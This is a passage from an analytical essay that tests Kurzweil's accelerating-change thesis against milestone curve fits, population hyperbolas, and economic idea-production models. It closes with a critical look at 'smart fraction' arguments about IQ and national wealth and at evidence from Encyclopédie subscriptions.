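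This estimate is weak because an exponential curve has no real knee, as Modis points out in the same review. A ceiling calculated from the knee is therefore only as reliable as the judgement that placed it. His S-curves have also failed as forecasts. In 2012 he argued that the boom in internet use was over for the time being and expected about a decade of slow growth, but the number of users more than doubled by 2025.

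He had a better test in the milestones themselves. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, the change each one introduces is inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve's rate of growth to these values, with the milestones numbered in order, and the two fits gave very different dates:

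- the exponential put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with one every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later;
- the S-curve put the next in 2033 and the one after that in 2078.

(The exponential reaches infinity because it rises with the number of the milestone, so each gap is a fixed fraction of the last. In calendar time this is hyperbolic growth.)

The exponential forecast failed. No milestones appeared on the first three dates it predicted, according to Modis's own update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The S-curve did better but also missed. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, ten years earlier than he had forecast. He expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052.

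For the new calculation, Modis started from the domestication of fire and reduced 128 entries to 14 milestones. He got 25 of the entries from ChatGPT, then checked and edited them. The result puts the peak of change at about the present, whereas his 2012 chapter put it in the mid-1990s, just before 2000, the year he was counting from. A real peak should not move when someone repeats the calculation later, so the shift of almost three decades suggests that the author's viewpoint affects the S-curve as well.

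### A hyperbola that ends in 2029

Korotayev found that Kurzweil had misidentified the shape of his own chart. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, first published the analysis, and he reissued it in 2025. He replaced each gap with its inverse, so that a gap of 100 years became a rate of one hundredth of a milestone per year. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had done the same with a list of his own. Korotayev then looked for the curve and the end date that best matched the rates, and obtained

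y = 2.054/x^1.003

where y is the number of milestones per year and x is the number of years remaining before 2029. The exponent is so close to 1 that he simplifies the formula to roughly 2/x. About 2 billion years before the endpoint, milestones come at a rate of one per billion years. By the year 29 the rate is one per thousand years, and by 1829 one per century.

This is hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite at x = 0. Its differential equation, dy/dt ≈ y²/2, is of the type that Kurzweil rejected in his appendix. His computing data follow a double exponential, but his milestones follow a curve with a true mathematical singularity only 16 years before his own date of 2045.

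R², the share of variation in the data that a curve accounts for, is 0.9989 for the hyperbola and 0.2755 for a simple exponential. This is strong evidence against describing these milestones as exponential in time, but much weaker evidence that history follows a law, because the rates range over about eight powers of ten and R² stays very high even when individual points are well off the curve. The formula gives a gap of 1.1 million years after the first stone tools, where the list has 1.6 million, and 108 million years after the first mammals, where the list has 71 million. More importantly, fading memory would produce an exponent of exactly 1 if people named equal numbers of events from each tenfold span of time.

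Only the last few milestones can distinguish an endpoint of 2029 from one of 2009 or 2049. A 20-year shift changes the time from the invention of agriculture to the endpoint by less than 0.2 percent, and makes no noticeable difference for anything older. The 2029 endpoint matches Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, but this is probably a coincidence, since he based that forecast on brains and computers.

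Korotayev had also doubted the milestones, and says he has many complaints about how Modis selected, described and dated them. He began to take the pattern seriously after he applied the same method to Panov's list. Panov had used entirely different sources, mostly in Russian, and neither man knew of the other's work. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, and the two sets only loosely resemble each other. Fitting the curve to Panov's list still gives y = 1.886/x^1.01, with an R² of 0.9991 and an endpoint in 2027.

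Korotayev takes the match as evidence of a real regularity in the evolution of life and society. But the two men disagreed about which events mattered, and still ended up with similar spacing between them. We would expect this if the spacing came from how people choose events, but also if both men were taking rough samples from a process that really did accelerate, so the match does not tell us which explanation is right.

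World population is a comparison that does not depend on anyone's choice of events. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that population since the year 1 had followed a hyperbola that would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. Korotayev writes a version of their formula as 215,000/(2027 − t), where t is the year and the result is in millions. For 1970 it gives 3.8 billion people, very close to the actual figure. For 2000 it gives 8 billion, when there were about 6.1 billion, and for 2020 it gives 31 billion, about four times the actual number. Growth began to fall below the curve in the early 1970s as families had fewer children.

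Korotayev reads the formula's endpoint, 2029, as a turning point, roughly when the old pattern must give way to a slower one. His main reason is that population growth slowed decades before it could become infinite, and he thinks the rate of major change has begun to slow too. The formula is hard to take literally in any case. Counting forward from the internet, which Modis dates to 1995, it puts further milestones at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, but Modis counts only one since 1995.

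Korotayev is right that the hyperbola cannot continue to its endpoint, but his comparison with population growth does not establish when technology will slow down or by how much. Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, and a slowdown in technology would need a different cause. He cites another writer's suggestions, including more expensive energy, limited natural resources and fewer fundamental discoveries in physics. These explanations need evidence that the milestone lists cannot provide.

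### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century raises a similar question about infinity, and the historian Michael Bess argues in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* that it leads to an absurdity. Kurzweil estimates that the progress of the twentieth century would take 20 years at the rate of progress in 2000. He expects as much progress again within 14 years, and again in the seven years after that. Bess continues the series by halving each interval, to 3.5 years, 1.75 years and so on. After fifteen steps and about 27 years, a century's worth of change takes roughly eight hours.

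But the step from 14 to seven does not mean that each later interval must also halve. Kurzweil's rule is that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. If the rate in 2000 is 1, then T years later the total progress, in years at the 2000 rate, is

P = (10/ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1)

Setting P to 20, 40, 60 and 80 shows that successive portions of 20 years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The first two are close to Kurzweil's 14 and seven, but the later ones shrink more and more slowly. For large n, the nth portion takes roughly 14.4/n years. The sum of such terms grows without limit, so the portions do not converge on a fixed date. Under this rule, 20 years' progress would not take as little as eight hours until about 2144, more than a century later than Bess calculates.

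Shortening the doubling time from ten years to nine and a half raises the century's total from 14,800 years of progress to Kurzweil's 20,000. His total follows from the doubling he assumes, so that assumption needs checking.

The rule cannot have held for long. If the rate of progress had always doubled every ten years, everything before 1900, including the steam engine, the telegraph and vaccination, would amount to five days of progress at the rate of 2000. Kurzweil avoids this result by saying that the doubling time was longer in the past. He then needs a measurement of how much longer, but nobody has measured "years of progress" for technology as a whole. The milestone chart cannot replace that measurement, because the choice of events may have created its trend.

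Bess's series does describe Korotayev's hyperbola almost exactly. On that curve the rate doubles whenever the time remaining halves, so from 2000 onwards successive doublings take 14.5, 7.25 and about 3.6 years, and all of them occur before 2029. Bess's objection therefore holds against a literal extrapolation of Kurzweil's chart but not against the rule Kurzweil states. Bess also compares exponential growth to a nuclear chain reaction, which stops when it runs out of fuel or blows the fuel apart. This more general point applies to both curves, but it doesn't establish when either would end.

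### Evidence that progress has slowed

Some critics deny that there has been any recent acceleration to extrapolate. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) compares his life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the first computers, while child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann was born in 1956 and thinks that the inventions of his lifetime, apart from information technology and the contraceptive pill, have made much less difference. One reader of the article shared this impression until he listed dozens of innovations since 1957, from medical scanners to satellite navigation. Such comparisons depend on what people remember, as the milestone chart does, and can be made to favour either side.

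Nordmann also has an argument against extrapolation that does not depend on his memories. People using a brain implant or similar device could send a computer 2 bits per minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and some enthusiasts inferred that such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann says that if the line is extended a little further, the computer will transmit thoughts before anyone has them. The calculation ignores the intense concentration that users needed to send each bit. In 2023 two Californian teams decoded attempted speech from the brains of paralysed people at 62 and 78 words per minute, about half the speed of conversation. The enthusiasts were therefore less wrong than he expected, but the teams reached these speeds by recording the brain's speech signals directly, and the earlier trend gave no indication of whether anyone would find a way to do that.

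Nordmann also argues that economic growth since 1750 is poor evidence of accelerating technology, because new markets and a finer division of labour can raise output too. Modis questions whether that growth is still exponential. In 2012 he found that an S-curve fitted American output about three times better than an exponential did. However, an S-curve should always fit at least as well, because it has one more adjustable number and is nearly identical to an exponential when its ceiling is very high.

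Critics often accuse Kurzweil of choosing technologies that suit his law. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* makes this accusation, and a commenter there complained that it is of little use without examples. Transport is a good example of a technology that doesn't fit the law. Long-distance passengers went from stagecoaches at perhaps 15 kilometres per hour in the 1820s to jets at about 900 in 1958, and airliners fly no faster today. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but no supersonic airliner has replaced it.

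Kurzweil can answer that his law applies mainly to information technologies, which aeroplanes are not. But then he can no longer use the milestone chart as evidence for it, since agriculture and the steam engine are not information technologies either.

Two attempts to measure innovation more systematically have also found a decline. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner took more than 7,000 important innovations from a reference work and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate per person peaked in 1873 and then fell. Kurzweil dismissed the list as arbitrary, a criticism that applies equally to his own milestones. People tend to remember recent events better, which should, if anything, have hidden a decline, although the editors may have left out recent innovations whose importance was not yet clear.

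Huebner measured innovation per person, but Kurzweil's claim is about the total. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so the rate per person could have fallen by three quarters without any fall in the total. Huebner's figures are still evidence against the idea that better tools make each generation more inventive. If tools did this, innovations per person should have risen.

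Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) used citations instead of lists of important events. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, they scored 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents by how later work cited them. If later authors cite a paper but not the earlier research it drew on, the paper has apparently displaced that research, and its score moves towards 1. If they cite both, the paper has built on that research, and its score moves towards −1. The average score for papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010, and patents showed a similar decline from 1980.

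In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst and colleagues (2024) attribute most of the apparent decline to papers whose references are missing from the database. These papers automatically get the maximum score, and they are more common among older records, so they raise the early averages. Park and his co-authors replied in 2025 that a substantial decline remains when they exclude those papers. Reference lists have also grown longer over the decades, which can lower the scores even if research has not changed. The size of the decline is therefore uncertain, and citation scores do not measure the speed of technology.

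The 2023 study also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents each year stayed roughly constant, while the total number grew enormously. If that result holds up despite the dispute over the data, a much larger research effort has been producing breakthroughs at about the same pace.

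## Growth models in which people produce the ideas

If a much larger research effort yields breakthroughs at about the same pace as before, any equation for technological progress should include the number of researchers. Kurzweil assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, whereas economists who study long-run growth usually assume that its growth depends on how many people are looking for ideas.

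### The self-driving objection

Some of Kurzweil's critics make the complaint in general terms, objecting that on his account it hardly matters who does the thinking. In *The many and the singularity*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, Hawkins argues that it gives ordinary people too little credit, dismissing them as "a passive mass". *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a mailing list post, argues that he gives too little credit to superhuman minds. It describes his version of events as the "inevitable, inexorable" course of ordinary technology, in which industry produces even superhuman AI and the pace changes only enough to keep his curves on track.

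The objection is that the growth rate of knowledge depends on the number of people looking for ideas as well as on their tools, and that this number rose throughout the period Kurzweil's data cover. He therefore credits tools with growth that people may have produced, and his extrapolation holds only if the number of researchers keeps rising. The objection is compatible with tools being useful, since engineers design chips faster with software than with pencils. The dispute is over whether better tools would keep progress exponential if the number of people using them stayed the same.

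### Von Foerster's doomsday

The idea that more people make for faster progress led to a startling forecast in 1960. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published the population hyperbola that Korotayev later compared with Kurzweil's milestones. They started from population biology, in which animals that compete for limited food multiply more slowly as their numbers rise. But people can communicate and form coalitions, so the three authors treated humanity as a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would be a stronger player, and its growth rate would rise with its size:

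dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Here N is the population, t is the year, and a₀ and k are constants. They fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ onwards, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent k came out at 0.99, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7 percent. Its endpoint, Friday 13 November 2026, is now about five weeks away. The choice of day was evidently a joke, because the stated uncertainty was five and a half years either way.

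| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| October 2026 | about 1,700 | a little over 8 |

For more than three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms makes the same observation about 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* According to *End of the world in 2026?*, population departed from the curve around 2000.

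Population growth stopped accelerating years before the total fell below the formula's curve, because population had built up a lead over it. To keep pace with the formula, population had to grow by 1.6 percent a year in the 1960s, 1.9 percent in the 1970s and 2.4 percent in the 1980s. The figures in Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) give actual growth of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 percent.

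*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the formula's failure to its lack of any limit on resources. That explanation fits the facts badly, since birth rates fell most in countries with plenty of food. The 1960 paper came closer by identifying the birth rate as what would have to change. It calculated that births must fall by about half, to a little over two children per family, and discussed laws and heavy taxes to bring this about. In most countries, families became smaller without such measures.

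The formula's long success does not show that larger populations invent more, because von Foerster and his colleagues fitted it only to population figures. They assumed the benefits of cooperation and did not measure any technology.

### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer supplied an economic mechanism and a way to test it. In his model, output depends on technology, A, and population, p, working a fixed amount of land:

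Y = Ap^α

The exponent α is less than 1, because each extra worker on crowded land adds less than the one before. Income per person is therefore Ap^(α − 1), which rises with technology and falls with crowding. Kremer followed Malthus in assuming that population grows whenever income is above some subsistence level, ȳ, and shrinks whenever income is below it. Population therefore settles at the size that technology can support:

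p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1 − α))

He then assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Ideas differ from most goods in that any number of people can use one at once, so it costs no more to invent a plough for a million farmers than for a hundred. A larger population has more inventors, and everyone can use what they invent. If g is the inventiveness of one person, technology grows at the rate gp. Combining this with the equation for population gives

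(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1 − α)

The growth rate of population, p, is proportional to p itself, so dp/dt is proportional to p² and population follows a hyperbola. This equation has the same form as dW/dt = W², which Kurzweil rejected as a model of how knowledge, W, grows.

The long-run data follow this pattern. Kremer puts population growth at less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from then until the year 1, and 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. By the 1960s it was 2 percent. The early figures involve much guesswork, but he found the same relationship in three other sets of estimates.

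A historical trend of this kind does not show what caused it. Kremer concedes that an exponential function of the date, with a suitable constant, can replace population as the explanation, though he knew of few economic variables that had grown that way for so long. Kurzweil might propose accumulated tools as the cause. To separate the effect of people from that of tools, we need to compare societies that started with similar tools but different numbers of people.

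Kremer tested his model on regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC. He assumed that population was at first proportional to land area, so the larger regions would have had more inventors. If his model was right, those regions should have had more advanced technology when Europeans restored contact after 1492.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
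|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |

Regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities, farms and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If land area made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four regions still inhabited, and 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

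Five regions are a very small sample, and they differed in more than size. The Old World had more animals and plants suitable for farming, which would have given it an advantage even with the same number of inventors. Tasmania's population density also overlaps with mainland Australia's, which Kremer attributes to the mainland's deserts. Still, a theory in which progress depends on tools alone doesn't explain why regions with similar tools progressed at such different speeds. Archaeologists have also found bone tools at older Tasmanian sites, but Tasmanians later lost the ability to make them. Knowledge can disappear when only a few people hold it, whereas in Kurzweil's equations it never declines.

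Researchers have since tested the effect of population on a smaller scale. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* compared islands around the time of early European contact and found simpler tools on those with fewer people. Two earlier statistical studies had found no such effect, but they covered continental peoples whose contact with neighbours nobody had measured, and a small group can borrow tools it did not invent. The island results therefore deserve more weight, though island size also affects which resources people have.

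### Jones's equation for ideas

Kremer's simple model assumes that technology grows in proportion to population, however advanced it already is. The Stanford economist Charles Jones allowed for the possibility that ideas become harder or easier to find. His idea production function, an equation for how fast new knowledge appears, is

dA/dt = θL^λA^φ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- A is the stock of ideas, which economists infer from productivity.
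- L is the number of researchers.
- θ is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many new ideas, and if it is 0.5 they produce only 1.4 times as many.
- φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Past discoveries help if φ is above zero and get in the way if it is below zero, as they would if people found the easy ideas first.

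Kurzweil's simplest model is the case where φ = 1 and L is constant. If L grows exponentially instead, the model produces his double exponential. The objection that technology drives itself in his model is therefore largely a disagreement about the value of φ.

To find the long-run growth rate, divide both sides by A:

(dA/dt)/A = θL^λ/A^(1 − φ)

Suppose that the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n. The top of the fraction then grows at λn. If knowledge grows at a rate we can call g_A, the bottom grows at (1 − φ)g_A. Knowledge can grow at a steady rate only if top and bottom grow equally fast, which requires λn = (1 − φ)g_A, so

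g_A = λn/(1 − φ)

This result holds for any φ below 1. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, estimates that φ is roughly −2 for the American economy if λ is 1. With these values, if the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, knowledge grows by 1/3 of a percent a year and doubles in about 210 years. If the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year, knowledge doubles in about 70 years.

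Jones thinks φ is below 1 mainly because growth has not accelerated. If φ were 1, growth should have risen along with the number of researchers. Instead, American income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and productivity growth has been stable or falling while the number of researchers has multiplied. Jones also reports estimates of 1 − φ for particular technologies, from about 0.2 for computer chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields. Kurzweil's model requires this number to be zero, and even the estimate for computer chips, which comes closest, is above that.

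These estimates already include the help researchers get from better tools, because computers and software are products of A. A negative φ for the economy means that ideas became harder to find faster than tools made finding them easier. The figure of −2 is rough, because productivity statistics miss much of the value of new products and nobody can say exactly who counts as a researcher. But the errors would have to be very large for the true value of φ to be 1.

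### If the number of researchers stops growing

When n is zero, the formula gives a long-run growth rate of zero. Knowledge does not stop growing, but each year's addition is a smaller percentage of what people already know. If growth is g₀ when the number of researchers levels off, then t years later it is

g₀/(1 + (1 − φ)g₀t)

The table starts from growth of 1 percent a year and compares Jones's φ of −2 with the φ of 1 that Kurzweil's model requires.

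| Years after researchers stop increasing | Annual growth, φ = −2 | Knowledge, φ = −2 | Knowledge, φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 33 | 0.5% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.25% | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 0.1% | 2.2 | 20 |

The two columns for knowledge are close together for the first few decades, so a person living through that period could easily mistake one case for the other. After three centuries, the columns differ by a factor of nine.

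This does not mean that recent growth has come mainly from rising population. Jones calculates that population growth accounts for only about 20 percent of American economic growth since 1950. The rest came from more schooling, from moving people and capital into work where they produced more, and from the rising share of people around the world who do research. He expects growth to slow because these gains cannot continue indefinitely. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, 20 years of it multiplies productivity by about 2.7, but the next generation gains nothing further from another 20 years of the same schooling. (Differences in ability and literacy raise a separate question, since a population of a given size may contain many capable researchers or few.)

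### The break of the 1960s

For most of history, technology increased the food supply, the extra food supported more people, and more people produced more technology. In the twentieth century, the food supply stopped determining population growth. Kremer explains this change by dropping the assumption that population adjusts instantly. Once technology improves faster than people can multiply, income per person rises, and at high incomes couples have fewer children. Population growth then slows even though the economy could support much faster growth.

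In a 2020 analysis for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman dates the peak of world population growth to 1968, at 2.1 percent a year. The rate had halved by the time he wrote. People still produced ideas, and ideas still raised output, but more output no longer made the population grow faster. In Jones's formula, n stopped rising, so there was no longer reason to expect long-run growth to keep accelerating.

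Roodman looked for the same pattern in the value of everything the world produces. His series begins at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people living on $400 a year each) and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. A hyperbola fits the series much better than an exponential. He added random shocks to allow for plagues, wars and other accidents, then simulated thousands of futures from 2019. Output reached infinity by 2047 in half of them, and the 95 percent range extends 16 years on either side of that date.

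That median is only two years from Kurzweil's 2045, but the agreement means little because the two dates are defined differently. Kurzweil's date depends on a threshold that he chose. Roodman's is when a hyperbola becomes infinite, which he does not think output can do. When the same model was started from 10,000 BC, the median explosion date was 1527.

The model also fits worst in the period that matters most for a forecast. When Roodman fitted it only to earlier data, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded at least 90 percent of his simulations. All four of his figures since 1990 are low compared with the model's predictions from earlier years. Recent growth has been slower and steadier than hyperbolic growth would be.

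The fall in births explains part of this, because fewer additional people means less additional output. It explains less convincingly why income per person stopped accelerating at around the same time. Fewer births in 1970 could not have reduced the number of researchers before the 1990s, and in the meantime the share of people doing research was rising. Someone who blames population can answer that the countries responsible for most inventions had been moving towards smaller families since the nineteenth century. That helps with the timing, but it implies a much longer change than a sharp break around 1960. The population figures are a good reason not to expect the old acceleration to resume on its own, but they are weaker evidence that it ended in a particular decade.

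### Shrinking populations

World population is still rising, but in 2024 the United Nations projected that it would peak in the 2080s and then fall. Jones includes a shrinking population among the forces that could slow the economy. Axios' *How economic growth can endure as population growth slows* (2021) reports his argument that fewer people could mean fewer ideas, and adds that better policies on education, opportunity and technology could offset the loss.

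His equation gives a more severe result for a permanent decline than for a constant population. Suppose that the number of researchers falls by a proportion m every year. Knowledge then approaches a ceiling. If it is growing at g₀ when the decline begins, the ceiling is

(1 + (1 − φ)g₀/(λm))^(1/(1 − φ))

times its starting level. With φ at −2, λ at 1, and both g₀ and m at 1 percent, people would never know more than about 1.6 times what they knew at the start. Even if φ were 1, as in Kurzweil's model, the ceiling would be only 2.7 times the starting level. Better tools would still speed up each remaining researcher's work, but by too little to make up for the loss of the others.

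The number of researchers need not fall when the population does, because only a small fraction of people do research and that fraction could rise for a long time. Jones points to "finding new Einsteins", meaning people with a talent for research who never had the chance to use it, particularly in China and India and among women everywhere. A rising fraction could postpone the ceiling by generations, but not forever, because it cannot exceed 100 percent.

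### What Kurzweil can say in reply

Kurzweil's position is better than his equations make it look. Technology feeds people, keeps more children alive, and pays for the schools and laboratories where they learn to do research. Farming, sanitation and medicine made it possible for world population to grow from about 4 million in 10,000 BC to 5.3 billion in 1990. If technology supports the people who invent new technology, then it does help to build its successors, even though people do the inventing.

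Kremer's model allows a stronger version of this reply. Because population in that model depends only on technology, we can substitute for p in the equation for ideas and remove people altogether:

dA/dt = constant × A^(1 + 1/(1 − α))

If α is two thirds, the exponent is 4. This equation includes technology but not population, even though it assumes that people make every invention. Population can be left out as long as it keeps pace with what technology can support. Kurzweil could therefore have been right to omit people when describing the distant past, and his double exponential would even have been too slow.

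The substitution works only while population follows technology, and it has not done so since the 1960s. Kurzweil's extrapolation to 2045 includes the period in which this link failed. To defend it, he needs to show that technology can increase the amount of research in some other way.

Roodman's analysis offers a possible explanation for accelerating growth. In a simple example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Each generation reinvests its output in all four inputs. The inputs double in the first generation and triple in the second, and because technology multiplies what the other three produce, output goes from 1 to 4 to 36. If technology stayed constant, output would go from 1 to 2 to 4, which is ordinary exponential growth. The acceleration can continue even when ideas are getting harder to find, because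 a richer world can pay for a larger search for them.

But labour in this example grows as fast as the money people invest in it, as if societies could buy more workers the way they buy machines. Roodman notes that an input whose growth does not depend on output can prevent the explosion if it is important enough to production. Human labour has been such an input since families stopped growing with income. Societies can still spend more on education and employ more of their people in research, which is how growth has continued since 1950, so Kurzweil's loop can run for several more decades. For it to continue after that, something other than people would have to count towards L in Jones's equation.

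## The claim that literate "smart fractions" drive progress

Jones's equation weights all researchers equally, but some writers think that only a small part of any population can make discoveries at all. They call this part the smart fraction, the share of people above some threshold of cognitive ability, and believe that it determines the pace of innovation or the level of wealth. If they are right, Kurzweil left out the need for people who are scarcer than researchers in general. He would need to show that able, educated people will keep growing in number, or that better tools can replace them.

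### The argument and its arithmetic

Applied to technology, the argument has four steps:

1. Only people above some threshold of ability make discoveries.
2. Among those people, only the literate can build on earlier work. The others have to rediscover it for themselves.
3. The pace of discovery therefore depends on the number of literate people above the threshold.
4. People solve the easy problems first, so this number has to keep growing just to hold progress steady.

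On this view, existing technology shows only which easy problems have already been solved. Each invention makes the next one harder, not easier as Kurzweil thinks.

A calculation shows why literacy matters so much to the argument. If ability scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, as on IQ tests, and making a discovery takes a score of 130, about 2.3 percent of people score high enough.

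| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 million | 20 million |
| Literacy | 10% | 100% |
| People above 130 | 2.3 million | 460,000 |
| Literate people above 130 | 230,000 | 460,000 |

Country B has a fifth of the people but twice as many potential discoverers. A prediction based only on population, as in Kremer's simple model, would wrongly put the larger country ahead.

The calculation assumes that literacy is independent of ability, so that 10 percent of the able people in country A can read. If priests and officials there chose clever children to teach, the result could easily change, because the two countries would be equal if 20 percent of able people in A could read. Schooling also tends to raise scores on ability tests, so B would have a larger share of people above the threshold as well as more readers.

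The fourth step weakens Kurzweil's extrapolation more if harder problems require more able people, because the number of people above a given level of ability falls very quickly as that level rises.

| Score needed | Share of people above it | Number in a population of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 9.1% | 9.1 million |
| 130 | 2.3% | 2.3 million |
| 145 | 0.13% | 135,000 |
| 160 | 0.003% | 3,200 |

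If the unsolved problems came to require a score of 145 instead of 130, the population would have to grow 17-fold to supply as many discoverers as before. Going from 145 to 160 would require a further 43-fold increase. Jones also allows for ideas becoming harder to find, but in his equation enough additional researchers can always make up for this, whereas with a rising threshold, additional researchers who score below it don't help.

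But nobody has shown that difficulty works this way. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones used American patent data to show that inventors were becoming older at their first patent, more specialised, and more likely to work in larger teams. This suggests that harder problems require longer training and more cooperation, which a society can supply without finding people of rarer ability.

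It is also unclear why discovery should follow the number of able people. In the comments on *1960 The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, an essay on LessWrong, one reader imagines that one person in a million is an irrepressible genius who makes one invention, so that inventions increase in line with population. Another suspects that progress on a given problem depends on the ability of the best person working on it. On the bell curve above, the score reached by one person in 100 million is only about 6 points higher than the score reached by one in 10 million, so a population ten times larger would have ten times as many geniuses, but its best mind would be only slightly better.

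### A theory of national wealth

The term "smart fraction" comes from a 2002 online essay, *The Smart Fraction Theory of IQ and the Wealth of Nations*, by the pseudonymous La Griffe du Lion, who proposed that a country's income per person is proportional to the share of its people with an IQ above about 108. Rindermann, Sailer and Thompson (2009), in *The impact of smart fractions, cognitive ability of politicians and average competence*, trace the general idea back to the Scottish psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who in 1937 recommended special support for intelligent children. They also note that the fraction is vague, since different writers might mean the top 10, 5, 1 or 0.1 percent.

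La Griffe took his data from the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, who had published average IQs for 81 countries together with income per person in 1998. Nobody had measured the share of people with IQs above 108 in each country, so he calculated it from the average by assuming a bell curve. His smart fraction therefore contained no information that the average did not, and a good fit with income could not show that the ablest people mattered more than everyone else.

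The fit does not even require a threshold. Dickerson (2006), in *Exponential correlation of IQ and the wealth of nations*, fitted the same countries with

GDP = a × 10^(b × IQ)

where GDP is income per person and a and b are constants. On this curve each additional IQ point raises income by the same percentage, wherever a country starts, and 10 points roughly double it. The share of people above a threshold rises in a similar way as the average rises. With La Griffe's threshold of 108, it is 3 percent for an average of 80, 12 percent for 90 and 30 percent for 100. One reader who tried to reproduce his calculation found that changing the threshold hardly affected how well the curve fitted. The data therefore cannot tell us whether the threshold exists.

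Some countries fitted neither curve. In Lynn and Vanhanen's figures, China had an average IQ of 100 and an income of $3,105 per person, while Australia had an average IQ of 98 and an income of $22,452. La Griffe's threshold gives China a slightly larger smart fraction than Australia, but Australians were seven times richer. China has grown much faster since, which is consistent with his theory, although a poor country that opens its markets can also grow quickly by adopting technology from abroad. In 2004 he replaced general IQ with verbal IQ, largely to explain the low incomes of some East Asian countries. The revised theory still needs to be tested on new data, because it was fitted to much the same countries.

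Even a successful theory of national wealth would not settle the argument with Kurzweil. Countries become rich partly by using other people's inventions, and income per person depends on the share of people who can do that. How fast humanity invents depends on the total number of such people. If Norwegians and Indians had the same distribution of ability, India would have about 250 times as many people as Norway above any given level, yet Norway is far richer.

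*Population with high IQ predicts real GDP better than population*, an informal analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, used the number of people with high IQs instead of their share of the population. This number predicted a country's total output slightly better than total population did. A commenter replied that the gap was too small to interpret and that different IQ data could reverse it. The criticism is reasonable because both predictors depend mostly on how large a country is.

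### Subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*

Economic historians have reached a related conclusion without using ability tests. They distinguish upper-tail human capital, the knowledge and skill of the most educated few, from average schooling. This distinction could explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, where only 11 percent of children were enrolled in primary school as late as 1855, while the Scandinavian countries fell behind even though almost all their people could read by 1800.

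The best test comes from *Human Capital and Industrialization* (Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2015). It uses subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, an eighteenth-century collection of scientific and practical knowledge, to measure how many people in each French town were interested in science and technology before industry arrived. A list kept by one of the publishers records more than 7,000 subscriptions to the most prominent edition, across 193 French cities. The subscribers whose names survive include many noblemen, officials and entrepreneurs with scientific interests.

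Squicciarini and Voigtländer compared each city's number of subscribers per head with its population growth between 1750 and 1850, when France industrialised. Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster, and the relationship was stronger than before 1750. More literate places were richer at any one time, but literacy at the start did not predict growth.

Several other measures gave the same pattern:

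- Soldiers from areas with more subscribers were taller after 1820, a sign of better nutrition and higher income, but the link was not statistically significant before 1750.
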